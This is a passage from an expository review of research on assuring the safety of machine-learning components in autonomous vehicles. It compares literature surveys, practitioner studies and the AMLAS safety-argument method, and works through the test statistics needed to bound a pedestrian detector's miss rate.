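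The same difficulty appears in the learning stage, where five of the ten challenges concern the link between a model and its operating conditions. One of them, ML01, is to choose performance measures that represent those conditions. Ashmore and colleagues complain that, because simple scores are easy to produce, researchers report too many of them without explaining their relevance.

MD01 calls for timely detection of distribution shift, which occurs when the inputs in use differ from those in the training data. Most detection measures need many inputs, so a car might pass many pedestrians before the system detects the shift. MD05 concerns how independent two models can be if they learned from the same data. Schwalbe and Schels later listed much the same gap in model diversity.

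Several of the data challenges concern simulation, such as showing that synthetic images suit the real domain (DM02) and that a complex simulator is accurate (DM11). The runway sign classifier, with its simulated fog, would need evidence of both. Ashmore and colleagues point out that only one of the 11 data challenges, the effect of imbalance on a model's performance, belongs to the core process of learning a model. A researcher who starts with a finished data set might never encounter the other ten.

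### Why some columns are sparse

Ashmore and colleagues explain the Accurate column by noting that many researchers work with ready-made data sets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Because someone else has already collected and labelled the data, researchers have little reason to publish methods for checking it. A company that builds a pedestrian detector needs such methods, because it has to collect images from its own cameras and pay people to label them.

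If the explanation is right, researchers who work with their own sensors should write more about accuracy. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) provides a partial test. It reviews 27 studies, published between January 2020 and February 2026, of systems such as vehicles and industrial machines. Fourteen of the studies deal with inaccurate, noisy or erroneous values, more than deal with any of the other 15 concerns. Only three deal with label quality and five with representativeness.

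This fits the explanation for sensor readings but does not explain the shortage of work on labels. The evidence is fairly weak, because the search required phrases such as "data quality", which probably favoured papers about noisy readings. Some of the systems may also have had no human labels to check.

Work on the deployment stage has moved faster. Ten of the 27 studies concern inputs unlike the training data, and runtime monitoring is the largest group of methods. But a monitor cannot make up for bad labels. Suppose labellers consistently failed to mark people walking astride a bicycle. The detector would learn to ignore such people, and the monitor, which compares new images with the training data, would not flag them as unusual. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that such problems can become part of the baseline and remain hard to detect while the system is running.

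The other sparse columns have different explanations. Few methods support preprocessing, perhaps because each problem needs its own. Few make models reusable or interpretable, and Ashmore and colleagues think this is because the research is newer, as the need became prominent only after deep learning made models more complex. Only two methods support updating a deployed model, which they attribute to hardly any manufacturer having a large fleet of autonomous systems in use. That explanation was reasonable in 2019, but companies now run driverless taxis in several cities, so a new survey that still found only two methods would need a different one.

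A column may also be sparse because of how the surveyors filled in the table. Like Schwalbe and Schels, they describe no search procedure. The journal version discusses quality control for crowdsourced labels and suggests a small in-house team for sensitive applications. Both would help with accuracy, but neither has a row in the table, so the Accurate column shows somewhat fewer methods than the text discusses.

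### What the stars measure

The key to each table defines a solid star as "supported" and a hollow one as "partly supported", but the survey gives no rule for telling them apart. Some of the solid stars are surprising:

- Measuring model coverage has a solid star under Comprehensive, although the text explains that nobody has demonstrated the practical benefit of coverage.
- Solvers also have a solid star under Comprehensive, a property that includes covering all the requirements and operating conditions. The proofs described in the text cover a small region around one input.
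- Confirming that the data software works has a solid star under Complete and only a hollow one under Accurate, yet the survey discusses this method in its section on accuracy.

A star therefore seems to mean that a method is relevant to a property. It does not show how much the method helps, how good the evidence is, or whether anyone has tried the method on a realistic system. Rabe and colleagues at least recorded what kind of evaluation each paper had.

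Adding up stars is therefore a mistake. The column for Complete has many stars, but measuring completeness over the operational domain is still an open challenge. An engineer could apply every method in that column and still not know how many street scenes the data lack. Blank cells are more useful, because if even a loosely relevant method would earn a star, a blank suggests that the surveyors knew of no relevant method. The missing rows on labelling show that blanks still need to be checked against the survey's text.

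Ashmore and colleagues could fairly argue that no single number would work better than their stars, because a method that halves the missed pedestrians for one detector in one city may do nothing for another detector. The stars work well as an index to the text, which describes the assumptions and limitations of many methods. Readers who use the tables alone will miss those details.

### From preprint to public guidance

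The journal version changed the text more than the tables. It defines assurance more narrowly, as evidence that supports safety arguments, and cites experience from more than 15 projects in York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. It also renames "Tolerated" as "Tolerable" and softens some demands. In the preprint, the output of a model in a safety-critical system "must be explainable", while in the journal version this "may be necessary". The journal version also adds an unnumbered challenge, how to trade one property against another. For example, making a model easier to explain might also make it easier to attack.

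The tables in the 2021 journal version have the same 62 rows as those in the 2019 version, so a count of the methods in them is current only to 2019. The lists also contain the same 35 challenges. Challenge MV03 is the formal verification of models other than neural networks. The journal version cites new work on nearest-neighbour models, Bayesian classifiers and support vector machines, but none of this work has its own row, and MV03 stays on the list.

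York also turned the survey into free online guidance. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which ran from 2018 to 2023 with £12 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university, began publishing an online Body of Knowledge in April 2020. It covers 67 areas, according to the announcement, *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020). The main page on machine learning, *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, reuses the survey's four stages, deployment properties and deployment methods. It also warns that some applications may need weekly or even nightly updates, which makes the two methods for updating seem especially few.

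*2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, by the same authors, reuses the four data properties and reduces the work to a short procedure. Engineers take the requirements, apply "appropriate methods" to each data activity until the training data have the desired properties, and then do the same independently for the verification data. The page omits the four input spaces and all 11 data challenges. *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, its counterpart for testing and proof, omits the eight verification challenges.

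Practical guidance has to be short, and both pages refer readers to the 2019 preprint for details of the methods. But an engineer who follows only the procedure would learn that situation coverage supports completeness, but not that completeness over the operational domain is impossible to measure. The programme has ended, and its website now presents the Body of Knowledge as part of an archive.

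The survey's required properties have stayed in use longer than its lists of methods. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) went on to set out a method for building safety arguments in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Borg and colleagues turned the data properties into concrete requirements for their pedestrian detector. Hodge and colleagues still require a safety argument to address the four data properties, though their list has "robustness" in place of the survey's "relevant".

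## Systematic literature reviews and studies of practitioners

Because neither Schwalbe and Schels nor Ashmore and colleagues described a literature search, a blank cell in their tables may only mean that they overlooked a method. A systematic literature review reduces this doubt and produces counts that readers can compare. These counts are less objective than they look because they depend on many small decisions about what to search for and which papers to keep.

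### From 13,464 search results to 217 papers

Tambon and colleagues asked how to certify a safety-critical system with learned components. They searched seven databases for papers published from January 2015 to September 2020, combining machine learning terms with "safety critical", "safety assurance" and "certification". "Certification" also brought up papers about educational certificates, and a full-text search returned a thesis because its author had certified that the work was original. The team therefore searched only titles, abstracts and keywords where the database allowed it, and used transport words such as "automotive" and "avionic" to narrow the results.

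| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search seven databases | 13,464 |
| Filter the Google Scholar results by title and abstract | 3,314 |
| Remove duplicates | 2,914 |
| Check the remaining Google Scholar results by hand | 1,463 |
| Apply the inclusion and exclusion rules | 249 |
| Read in full and drop papers outside the scope | 225 |
| Score the quality of each paper | 213 |
| Add four papers that the others often cited | 217 |

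Google Scholar supplied 11,912 of the 13,464 original results, and only 290 of those 11,912 were left when the reviewers began to apply their rules. The original total therefore reflects how Google Scholar searches more than how much has been written about certification.

Two reviewers applied the rules independently. They agreed to reject 1,000 papers and accept 163, and they disagreed about 300. After discussion they accepted 86 of the 300, so they had initially disagreed about more than a third of the 249 papers that passed this step. Another team could repeat the search exactly and still select a noticeably different set of papers.

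The quality check was lenient. Reviewers gave each paper 0 to 2 points on seven general questions, such as whether it analysed its own limitations. To pass, a paper needed 7 of the 14 points, including at least one for its relevance to certification. A paper could pass with no points for its limitations, its method or its experiment, and the check removed only 12 papers. Inclusion among the 217 papers is therefore weak evidence that a result would hold up in a safety case.

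### What the 217 papers cover

Tambon and colleagues sorted the papers into six groups. Counting the entries in their appendix gives the approximate size of each group. Another 11 papers fit none of the groups.

| Group | Question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Can a proof or a test show that the model has a stated property? | 75 |
| Robustness | Does the model still work when inputs are altered or unusual? | 45 |
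| Uncertainty | Can the system flag outputs that are likely to be wrong? | 37 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Can a system that learns by trial and error avoid dangerous actions? | 24 |
| Explainability | Can a person find out why the model gave an output? | 14 |
| Direct certification | How would a whole certification process work? | 14 |

Nearly three-quarters of the papers use neural networks. Tambon and colleagues recommend extending the work to random forests and gradient boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and often do as well as neural networks on tabular data. This extension would matter for a model that predicts brake wear from sensor readings, though it matters little for a pedestrian detector.

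The data sets are a bigger worry. MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet were the most common, and only about a fifth of the data sets had a direct connection with driving or aviation. Researchers like MNIST because its images are only 28 by 28 pixels, so experiments run quickly, and because people can see at once whether an answer is right. But a good result on handwritten digits doesn't show that a method works on street scenes. Aviation has a standard test problem, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, but driving had no equivalent that most researchers used.

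About 40% of the papers had authors or funding from industry, and 32% came from universities and companies working together. Tambon and colleagues wanted more such partnerships, partly because companies hold more realistic data.

Their most useful finding for safety cases is that researchers mostly study the six groups separately. One of the papers shows why this is dangerous. It describes images made to be both adversarial and unlike the training data, which fooled detectors for adversarial images as well as detectors for unfamiliar ones. An engineer who installed one detector of each kind, each with good published results, might count them as two layers of protection even though a single image could fool both.

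The separation also causes a less obvious problem because many methods change the model. Training a network to resist adversarial images can require a larger network, which is harder to explain, and nobody knew how this training would interact with the changes researchers make to measure uncertainty. If an engineer takes a robustness result from one paper and an uncertainty result from another, the results may apply to different networks, and perhaps neither applies to the network in the car.

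None of the six groups is about data, because Tambon and colleagues chose to review methods at the level of the algorithm and the system's structure. The problems behind Ashmore and colleagues' 11 data challenges therefore have no separate group. Tambon and colleagues do warn, near the end, that a model can have every property they discuss while its data give an incomplete picture of the world.

### Reviews with a wider scope

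*Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* (Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues, 2022) covers fields beyond transport, and other kinds of AI as well as machine learning. In August 2022 the team collected 5,090 papers, with no limit on publication date. They judged 4,112 irrelevant from the title, abstract and keywords. Of the rest, they read in full the 329 that appeared to deal with the safety assurance of AI in safety-critical functions.

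The review team rated 115 of the 329 papers, or 35%, as low quality. The rating measured how much a paper contributed to the review's own question, so it does not show that a third of the field's research is poor. The team had put 73 of the 115 papers in more than one category at the abstract stage, often because the abstract did not make the paper's subject clear. Many of these papers may be good work on another subject.

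The papers follow five main approaches: testing the AI from the outside, limiting its outputs with conventional software, designing it to fail safely, inspecting its internals, and setting up a safety process for its whole life cycle. There are many process papers, but they give engineers little to use. Silva Neto and colleagues describe life cycles of five, eight and twelve steps from three teams, none of which tried its life cycle on a case study. The reviewers are also sceptical about inspecting large networks. They argue that engineers who understood the internals well enough to check them could have built a simpler model in the first place, so they want more research on models that are understandable from the start. This argument is unconvincing for pedestrian detection, where nobody has a simple model that works well.

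The review ends with 15 themes for future research, including analysing data sets from a safety perspective, designing explainable AI, justifying the settings that control training, and assuring AI built directly into hardware. Tambon and colleagues have six groups, and much of the difference comes from scope, since they excluded hardware.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) identifies five open challenges where machine learning falls short of engineering standards: design specification, implementation transparency, testing and verification, performance and robustness, and runtime monitoring. It then sorts about 300 papers under three strategies: designing inherently safe models, improving model performance and robustness, and detecting errors at runtime.

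The taxonomy is meant as a checklist. Suppose a team has improved its pedestrian detector with a larger network, more images and better training. These improvements all fall under the second strategy, so the checklist would show that the team has nothing to catch the remaining errors. The taxonomy covers only the model and leaves out the hardware and the safety of the car as a whole.

Mohseni and colleagues also put the problem of representativeness in mathematical form. The true error of a model *h* is

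R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D

where *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer and *D* is the distribution of cases that the model will meet. Nobody knows *D* for town streets, so engineers estimate R(h) by the share of mistakes on a test set. The estimate is sound if the test cases also come from *D*. If they come from somewhere else, such as one sunny city, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise without making it right.

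Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, sorted the literature by whether AI is part of the product, continues learning while the product runs, or is used in development, for instance to generate tests. They called the literature vast and fragmented, and found no generally accepted methods or tools for developing safety-critical systems with AI.

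They also give a sense of how much the two fields' standards of reliability differ. For the most critical systems, safety standards allow about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Machine learning researchers often regard 99% accuracy as excellent. A detector in such a system that processes ten images a second and gets 1% of them wrong makes 360 mistakes an hour. To meet the target, engineers would have to show that no more than one in 360 billion of these mistakes leads to a dangerous failure. Most single mistakes are harmless, but no test set is large enough to demonstrate such a low rate directly.

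### Reviews since large language models

Newer reviews tend to cover one part of the subject. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), for example, covers hazards in automated driving that arise without a malfunction. Gopinath and colleagues' review covers only data quality.

In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed what engineers do once a model is in use. MLOps is the work of deploying, monitoring and updating models. The reviewers kept 29 papers from 2,590 database records, then added 11 by following references and four from recent conferences. The 44 papers describe drift monitors, audit logs, records of where data and models came from, and automatic checks that block an unsafe update. Many of the papers stop at a design or prototype, and few test their mechanisms under realistic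 conditions. The mechanisms are rarely connected. For example, a monitor may raise an alarm that isn't linked to the model's training data or to the person who should act on it.

Nirujan and colleagues are unusually open about how hard the selection was. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and only 0.28 for the 455 papers they read in full.

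Reviewers who reject nearly every paper can agree fairly often and still have a low kappa. If each reviewer had wanted to keep a tenth of the papers, they would have agreed by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on about 87%. Even so, they would have disagreed on the other 13%, or about 59 papers, which is twice as many as the 29 they kept. Tambon and colleagues' reviewers would have a kappa of about 0.39 if each had wanted to keep half of the 300 disputed papers.

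One of the older reviews is also out of date on language models. Tambon and colleagues found no papers specific to language processing and suggested that it had few safety-critical uses, which was reasonable in 2021. Since then, researchers have built driving systems around vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and vision-language-action models, which also plan or control movement. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a vision-language-action model may brake for objects that do not exist or fail to detect a pedestrian. It can also inherit weaknesses to attack from general-purpose models.

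Two experiments from November 2026 suggest what evidence a safety case for these systems would need. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open-source vision-language models and found that they made confident driving decisions even without an image. The models relied heavily on patterns in language, yet gave plausible explanations. An assessor who accepted such an explanation as evidence of what the model had seen would be misled.

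*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, 2026) presents 20,151 questions about driving scenes. Each question has one version with enough visual evidence to answer it and one without, which the model should decline to answer. The best model without special training answered 67% of the questions correctly when the evidence was strong. But a model answered or declined as it should and also identified all the relevant parts of the scene in only 22% of the matched cases.

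### Asking engineers

Reviews of papers show what researchers have worked on, which may differ from what delays engineers. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) covers both. Markus Borg, who later led the SMIRK safety case, worked on it with researchers and engineers in Sweden, some of them at the truck maker AB Volvo.

Borg and colleagues collected the literature by snowballing. They began with 14 papers and repeatedly added relevant papers that cited, or were cited by, those they already had, until they had 64. Snowballing suits a new field in which researchers have not settled on common terms, although it can miss a group of papers that mostly cite each other. Most of the 64 papers came from two periods, with 29 from 2002 to 2007, mainly on neural networks for flight control, and 25 from 2013 to 2016, mainly on cars. Borg and colleagues concluded that carmakers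 could learn from aerospace engineers who had faced similar problems a decade earlier.

Meanwhile, the researchers held six workshops with their industrial partners, using a camera that detects animals on the road as an example. Participants constantly brought up robustness, though they often meant little more by it than "something you can trust". They also asked practical questions, such as whether a truck maker can reuse images from a car, whose camera sits lower, and whether engineers can treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure, for which ISO 26262 already has target rates. They particularly liked the idea of a safety cage, a monitor that checks whether each input resembles the training data and hands over to conventional software if it does not.

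In July and August 2017, 49 practitioners answered a questionnaire. Twenty worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace, and 38 of the 49 worked mainly in Europe. They rated the importance of seven challenges and the promise of five kinds of solution, mostly drawn from the papers. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisation found verifying and validating machine learning particularly difficult, and only ten thought it was well prepared.

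Practitioners roughly agreed with the papers about the challenges. The papers most often discussed the huge number of possible inputs, followed by robustness. Practitioners put robustness first, and 29 of the 42 who rated it called it extremely important.

The papers and the practitioners differed more on solutions. Nine papers proposed probabilistic methods, such as confidence intervals, making them the most common proposal, but practitioners rated them the least promising. Practitioners preferred simulated test cases, which 30 considered extremely or moderately promising. Only five papers proposed ways to design test cases.

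None of the solutions proposed in the papers dealt with specifying requirements or with systems engineering, which here means combining learned and conventional components. Respondents who thought their organisation well prepared tended to rate systems engineering as more important (a rank correlation of 0.57). Borg and colleagues suggest that such organisations have moved beyond the problems of single components, but only ten respondents thought their organisation well prepared, so this is weak evidence at most.

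The preferences also need careful reading. Borg and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups. None claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and eight had no knowledge of it, so some may have rated probabilistic methods poorly because they did not know them. The popularity of simulation also does not make it good evidence. In an earlier study by Knauss and colleagues, which Borg and colleagues summarise, 26 experts in five countries named simulation as one of the main difficulties in testing automated vehicles.

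### The gaps side by side

The surveys use different names for similar problems, so the table below matches gaps by meaning. It includes the surveys by Schwalbe and Schels, by Ashmore and colleagues, and by Rabe and colleagues, who counted papers by development phase.

| Gap | Surveys that report it |
|---|---|
| Requirements in a form that engineers can check | Schwalbe and Schels; Ashmore and colleagues; Borg and colleagues; Tambon and colleagues; Mohseni and colleagues; Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues |
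| Evidence that the data suit the operational domain | Schwalbe and Schels; Ashmore and colleagues; Borg and colleagues; Rabe and colleagues; Tambon and colleagues; Silva Neto and colleagues |
| Explanations that an assessor can rely on | Schwalbe and Schels; Ashmore and colleagues; Tambon and colleagues; Silva Neto and colleagues; Mohseni and colleagues; Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues |
| Trials under realistic conditions | Rabe and colleagues; Tambon and colleagues; Silva Neto and colleagues; Nirujan and colleagues |
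| Proofs for large networks and complex inputs | Schwalbe and Schels; Tambon and colleagues; Mohseni and colleagues |
| Dependable detection of errors or unfamiliar inputs at runtime | Ashmore and colleagues; Tambon and colleagues; Mohseni and colleagues |
| Integration of the model into the whole system | Borg and colleagues; Rabe and colleagues |
| Independence of redundant models | Schwalbe and Schels; Ashmore and colleagues |
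| Methods that work together | Tambon and colleagues; Nirujan and colleagues |
| Ways to check that labels are right | Ashmore and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning beyond toy tasks | Tambon and colleagues |
| Safety of AI built into hardware | Silva Neto and colleagues |

The gaps in requirements and data are the best supported, because researchers found them by sorting methods by hand, by searching databases and by talking to engineers. Each approach misses different things, so all three are unlikely to produce the same false gap. The gap in explanations recurs just as often, but in 2017 it worried researchers more than engineers.

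The surveys are not independent of one another, though. Mohseni and colleagues discuss Ashmore and colleagues' survey, Silva Neto and colleagues compare their review with Tambon and colleagues', and Borg and Englund co-wrote Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues' survey. The surveys must also cover many of the same papers. Agreement among the six is therefore weaker evidence than six independent findings would be.

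A gap that only one survey reports may still be important. Wrong labels could undermine every test result for a pedestrian detector, but only Ashmore and colleagues noticed how few methods deal with them, because only their survey had a column for accuracy.

### Why a category may be empty

The simplest reason for a gap in a review is that the reviewers excluded the subject. Tambon and colleagues left out hardware, security, privacy and methods that nobody could extend to transport. They had good reasons, such as that security affects all software, but an attacker who alters a road sign can still cause a crash. A safety engineer cannot tell from their review whether methods for such threats exist.

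Search terms have a similar effect. Tambon and colleagues' rules would admit a hospital's method for checking the labels on medical scans if it could also work for street images, but a search built around safety-critical systems and transport might miss it. Their tests showed that papers on their subject often use "safety-critical" where one might expect "certification", and they acknowledge that they may have missed papers with more general wording.

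The gaps in a review also depend on the period it covers. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2020) reviews papers from 2011 to 2018, and Tambon and colleagues point out that it does not cover uncertainty or unfamiliar inputs. But most of the papers in Tambon and colleagues' own review date from 2019 and 2020, so newer work may have filled part of this apparent gap within two years.

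The kinds of publication a review accepts also affect what it covers. Silva Neto and colleagues rejected preprints because nobody had formally reviewed them, while Tambon and colleagues accepted them. Rejecting preprints improves the average quality of the papers, but the review then misses recent work in a field where researchers publish quickly. Ashmore and colleagues' survey was a preprint for about two years, and a review that excluded preprints would have missed it during that time.

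Finally, companies may have methods that they never publish. Borg and colleagues' workshop participants said they had to rely on many immature in-house tools to manage neural networks. Together with the ten respondents who felt well prepared, this suggests that the Swedish car industry had few finished but unpublished solutions in 2017. This is weak evidence about companies that run driverless taxis today, which must have some way of deciding that a new version is safe enough to release.

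Review authors have addressed some of these doubts. Borg and colleagues call their choice of 14 starting papers a major threat to validity, and had two researchers propose each new paper and two others check it. Tambon and colleagues also used two reviewers, asked some papers' authors to correct their summaries, and published their data so others can check the selection. These steps protect against careless reading and personal preference.

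Tambon and colleagues go further and argue that, with over 200 varied papers, their conclusions would have been the same if they had included the missing fields. This reply is weaker because a large sample reduces the effect of chance omissions but cannot make up for a subject that the review's rules exclude, such as hardware.

Their review also shows that a category can contain many papers and still lack evidence that a safety case needs. Fifteen of the papers are about detecting inputs unlike the training data. Researchers usually test such a detector by mixing images from two different collections, such as handwritten digits and printed letters, and measuring how well it separates them. Tambon and colleagues object that the second collection cannot represent every unfamiliar input a system might encounter. They found no method that guarantees how often a detector would miss an unfamiliar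 input and the model would then make an unsafe prediction. A safety case needs this rate if it relies on the detector to protect pedestrians.

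## From a missing method to a missing step in a safety argument

A survey can show that no published method gives the miss rate of a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but engineers still have to work out whether their own safety case depends on that rate. They can do this with the help of argument patterns, which are reusable templates of claims and required evidence, with blanks for the details of a particular system. When engineers fill in the blanks, a missing method shows up as a claim without supporting evidence.

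Suppose the pedestrian detector must miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. An encounter is one pedestrian whom the car must detect in time to brake, no matter how many video frames the person appears in.

### From a table of methods to a tree of claims

In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020) built an argument pattern around the required properties in Ashmore and colleagues' survey. The pattern's top claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in its operating context. Test results support this claim, but it also relies on the description of the operating environment, the requirements, the model, the development data and the test data. If any of these is wrong, the top claim can be false even if every test result is correct.

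Picardi and colleagues therefore put an "assurance claim point" on each of these five items, and another on the test results. At each point, engineers must give a separate argument for trusting the item. These arguments all follow one template, in which engineers name the properties the item should have and the activities that ensure them. The development data, for example, should have the four properties from the survey, which are relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Engineers describe what they did to achieve each one and attach the evidence.

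In one example, engineers require an accuracy of at least 0.98 when the camera lens has a scratch of up to 1 mm. They add artificial scratches to the training images, then test the model on pictures taken through lenses scratched in a laboratory. Another example concerns people pushing bicycles, who caused earlier systems to fail. It requires only "sufficient samples" of such people, and the evidence is an analysis showing that the data do not under-represent them. Both examples fill the template, but the second does not specify how many samples are sufficient.

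A blank cell in a survey's table of methods matters to a safety case only if the argument depends on a claim that the missing method would support. Ashmore and colleagues, for instance, found few methods for making models reusable, but this research gap doesn't affect Picardi and colleagues' example argument, which leaves out reusability because it matters less for safety.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

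The York group then developed the patterns into a full method, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins and colleagues published version 1 in 2021. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues revised it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) and credited Ashmore and colleagues' survey as the method's initial basis. Engineers draw the patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, in which boxes hold claims and a diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

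AMLAS has six stages, each of which ends with a filled-in pattern. Together, the patterns form the safety case for the learned component. Borg and colleagues count 34 items of evidence produced by version 1, although six of them are blank patterns.

| Stage | Evidence that engineers must produce | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the component, with descriptions of the system and its environment | Miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters on town streets in daylight |
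| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and the results of validating them | Draw boxes at most 10% larger than needed to enclose each person |
| 3. Data | Data requirements with reasons, three data sets, a log of how engineers made them, validation results | Labels mark the part of each person nearest the road |
| 4. Learning | The model, a development log, internal test results | Reasons for choosing this network and its alarm threshold |
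| 5. Verification | Test results or proofs for every requirement, and a log of how engineers obtained them | Tests on images that the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, integration test results, arrangements for monitoring | A light sensor returns control to the driver at dusk |

The first two stages connect the component to the hazards, the step Salay and colleagues found missing in an earlier template. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this step with stop signs. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, then divide that by the estimated number of signs a car passes in that distance to get an acceptable miss rate per sign. They then use the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

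The next step in the example is weaker. Paterson and colleagues replace this requirement, and two others on false alarms and position, with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. That score combines missed objects, false alarms and how well the boxes fit, so detectors with quite different miss rates could all reach it. They say that engineers must show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, but the example does not show this.

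AMLAS also leaves some claims for others to support. Stage 1 assumes that the wider safety process gave the component the right requirements. That assumption failed for a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Its developers missed the hazard that the system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue, and found it only during deployment. In stage 5, Hawkins and colleagues leave two claims undeveloped: that the test platform resembles the real one, and that the mathematical model behind a proof matches the trained network and its environment, so a team that needs either claim must find its own evidence.

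### How many encounters are enough

Suppose that the detector's true miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. Its chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. Engineers want *n* to be large enough that such a run of luck would happen only 5% of the time:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 encounters without a miss support the claim with 95% confidence. If the detector misses one pedestrian, the team needs about 47,000 encounters in total.

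The encounters must be independent. Thirty thousand frames of one person crossing the road count as one encounter. Thirty thousand people filmed at the same crossing on one afternoon count as more than one but fewer than 30,000, because they share the same light and background.

The verification data in AMLAS do not suit this calculation. Paterson and colleagues want those data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, which is a good way to find faults, and do not require them to be balanced or complete. But if a tenth of the test encounters take place in fog and only a thousandth of the real ones do, the test results give a poor estimate of the share of pedestrians missed on the street. The engineers need either a second sample from ordinary traffic or a reliable record of how often each difficult case occurs, which they can use to reweight the test results.

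In the 2025 patterns, this problem falls under a claim that the test data are sufficient for the operating context. The 2021 text leaves the justification to a verification log. The explicit claim is an improvement because a reviewer can see that it needs support.

### What the tests leave out

Even a sample from ordinary traffic may leave out some kinds of encounter. Let *c* be the share of real encounters that the tests stand for. Among these, the tests limit the miss rate to 0.0001. The tests show nothing about the rest, so a cautious engineer assumes that the detector misses all of them:

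guaranteed bound = c × 0.0001 + (1 − c)

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula of the same form for a component that recognises stop signs. Its worst case covers use outside the intended scope, such as a car approved for Germany that crosses into France. The paper assumes that the component always fails outside the scope because nobody can test a representative sample of everything there. The same reasoning applies to encounters on the intended streets that the tests do not represent.

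| Share of real encounters that the tests stand for (*c*) | Bound after 30,000 tests without a miss | Bound after 3 million tests without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |

When *c* is 0.99, running a hundred times more tests changes almost nothing, because the new tests all come from the same 99% of encounters. The safety case still lacks an argument for the value of *c*, and more tests of the same kind cannot provide one.

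The worst case is pessimistic, because a detector that has never encountered anyone in a carnival costume will probably still recognise some people who wear one. But the engineers need evidence for that too. If they knew which encounters made up the missing 1%, about 300 tests of those encounters without a miss would limit the miss rate among them to 1 in 100. The overall bound would then improve to about 1 in 5,000, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. A few hundred tests of the missing encounters would therefore achieve far more than three million tests that leave them out. But nobody knows what is in the missing 1%. This is a practical consequence of Ashmore and colleagues' open challenge, completeness over the operational domain.

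Stage 3 of AMLAS can reveal part of it. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of occlusion, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might show that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team can then photograph one. But even if the data covered every combination, the team could not find the value of *c* without knowing how many real encounters fall under each combination, whether those encounters are alike, and which conditions the combinations leave out.

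Wrong labels also limit what tests can show. Kläs and colleagues add the share of wrong labels to the bound, cautiously assuming that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure. Their example requires 99.99% confidence that the component misses fewer than 1 in 500 stop signs. If every label is correct and the component is never used outside its scope, it must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test on 100,000 images. If 1 in 1,000 labels is wrong, the limit drops to 64.

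The effect is worse for the pedestrian detector because its target is stricter. With the same share of wrong labels, its bound can never fall below 1 in 1,000, no matter how many tests it passes. To meet the target, its labels would have to be wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. The survey's sparse column for accuracy therefore looks much more serious. Careful labelling helps. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

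A monitor that runs while the car is driving can improve the bound, but only if engineers can measure how well it works. Kläs and colleagues give credit to a monitor that catches 85 of about 200 dangerous failures in testing, which they count as at least 30% after allowing for chance. They also give credit to a GPS check that detects when the car has left Germany. However, they share Tambon and colleagues' doubts about how detectors for unfamiliar inputs are tested, and think it questionable to give advanced ones numerical credit. They still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence. Installing one could make the car safer, but a team could not use it to make up for a low value of *c*.

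### When two detectors miss the same person

Engineers might try to reach the target with two detectors, each of which misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.001 × 0.001 of encounters, or 1 in 1,000,000. The approach also seems to need little testing, since about 3,000 encounters without a miss would support the claimed miss rate for each detector.

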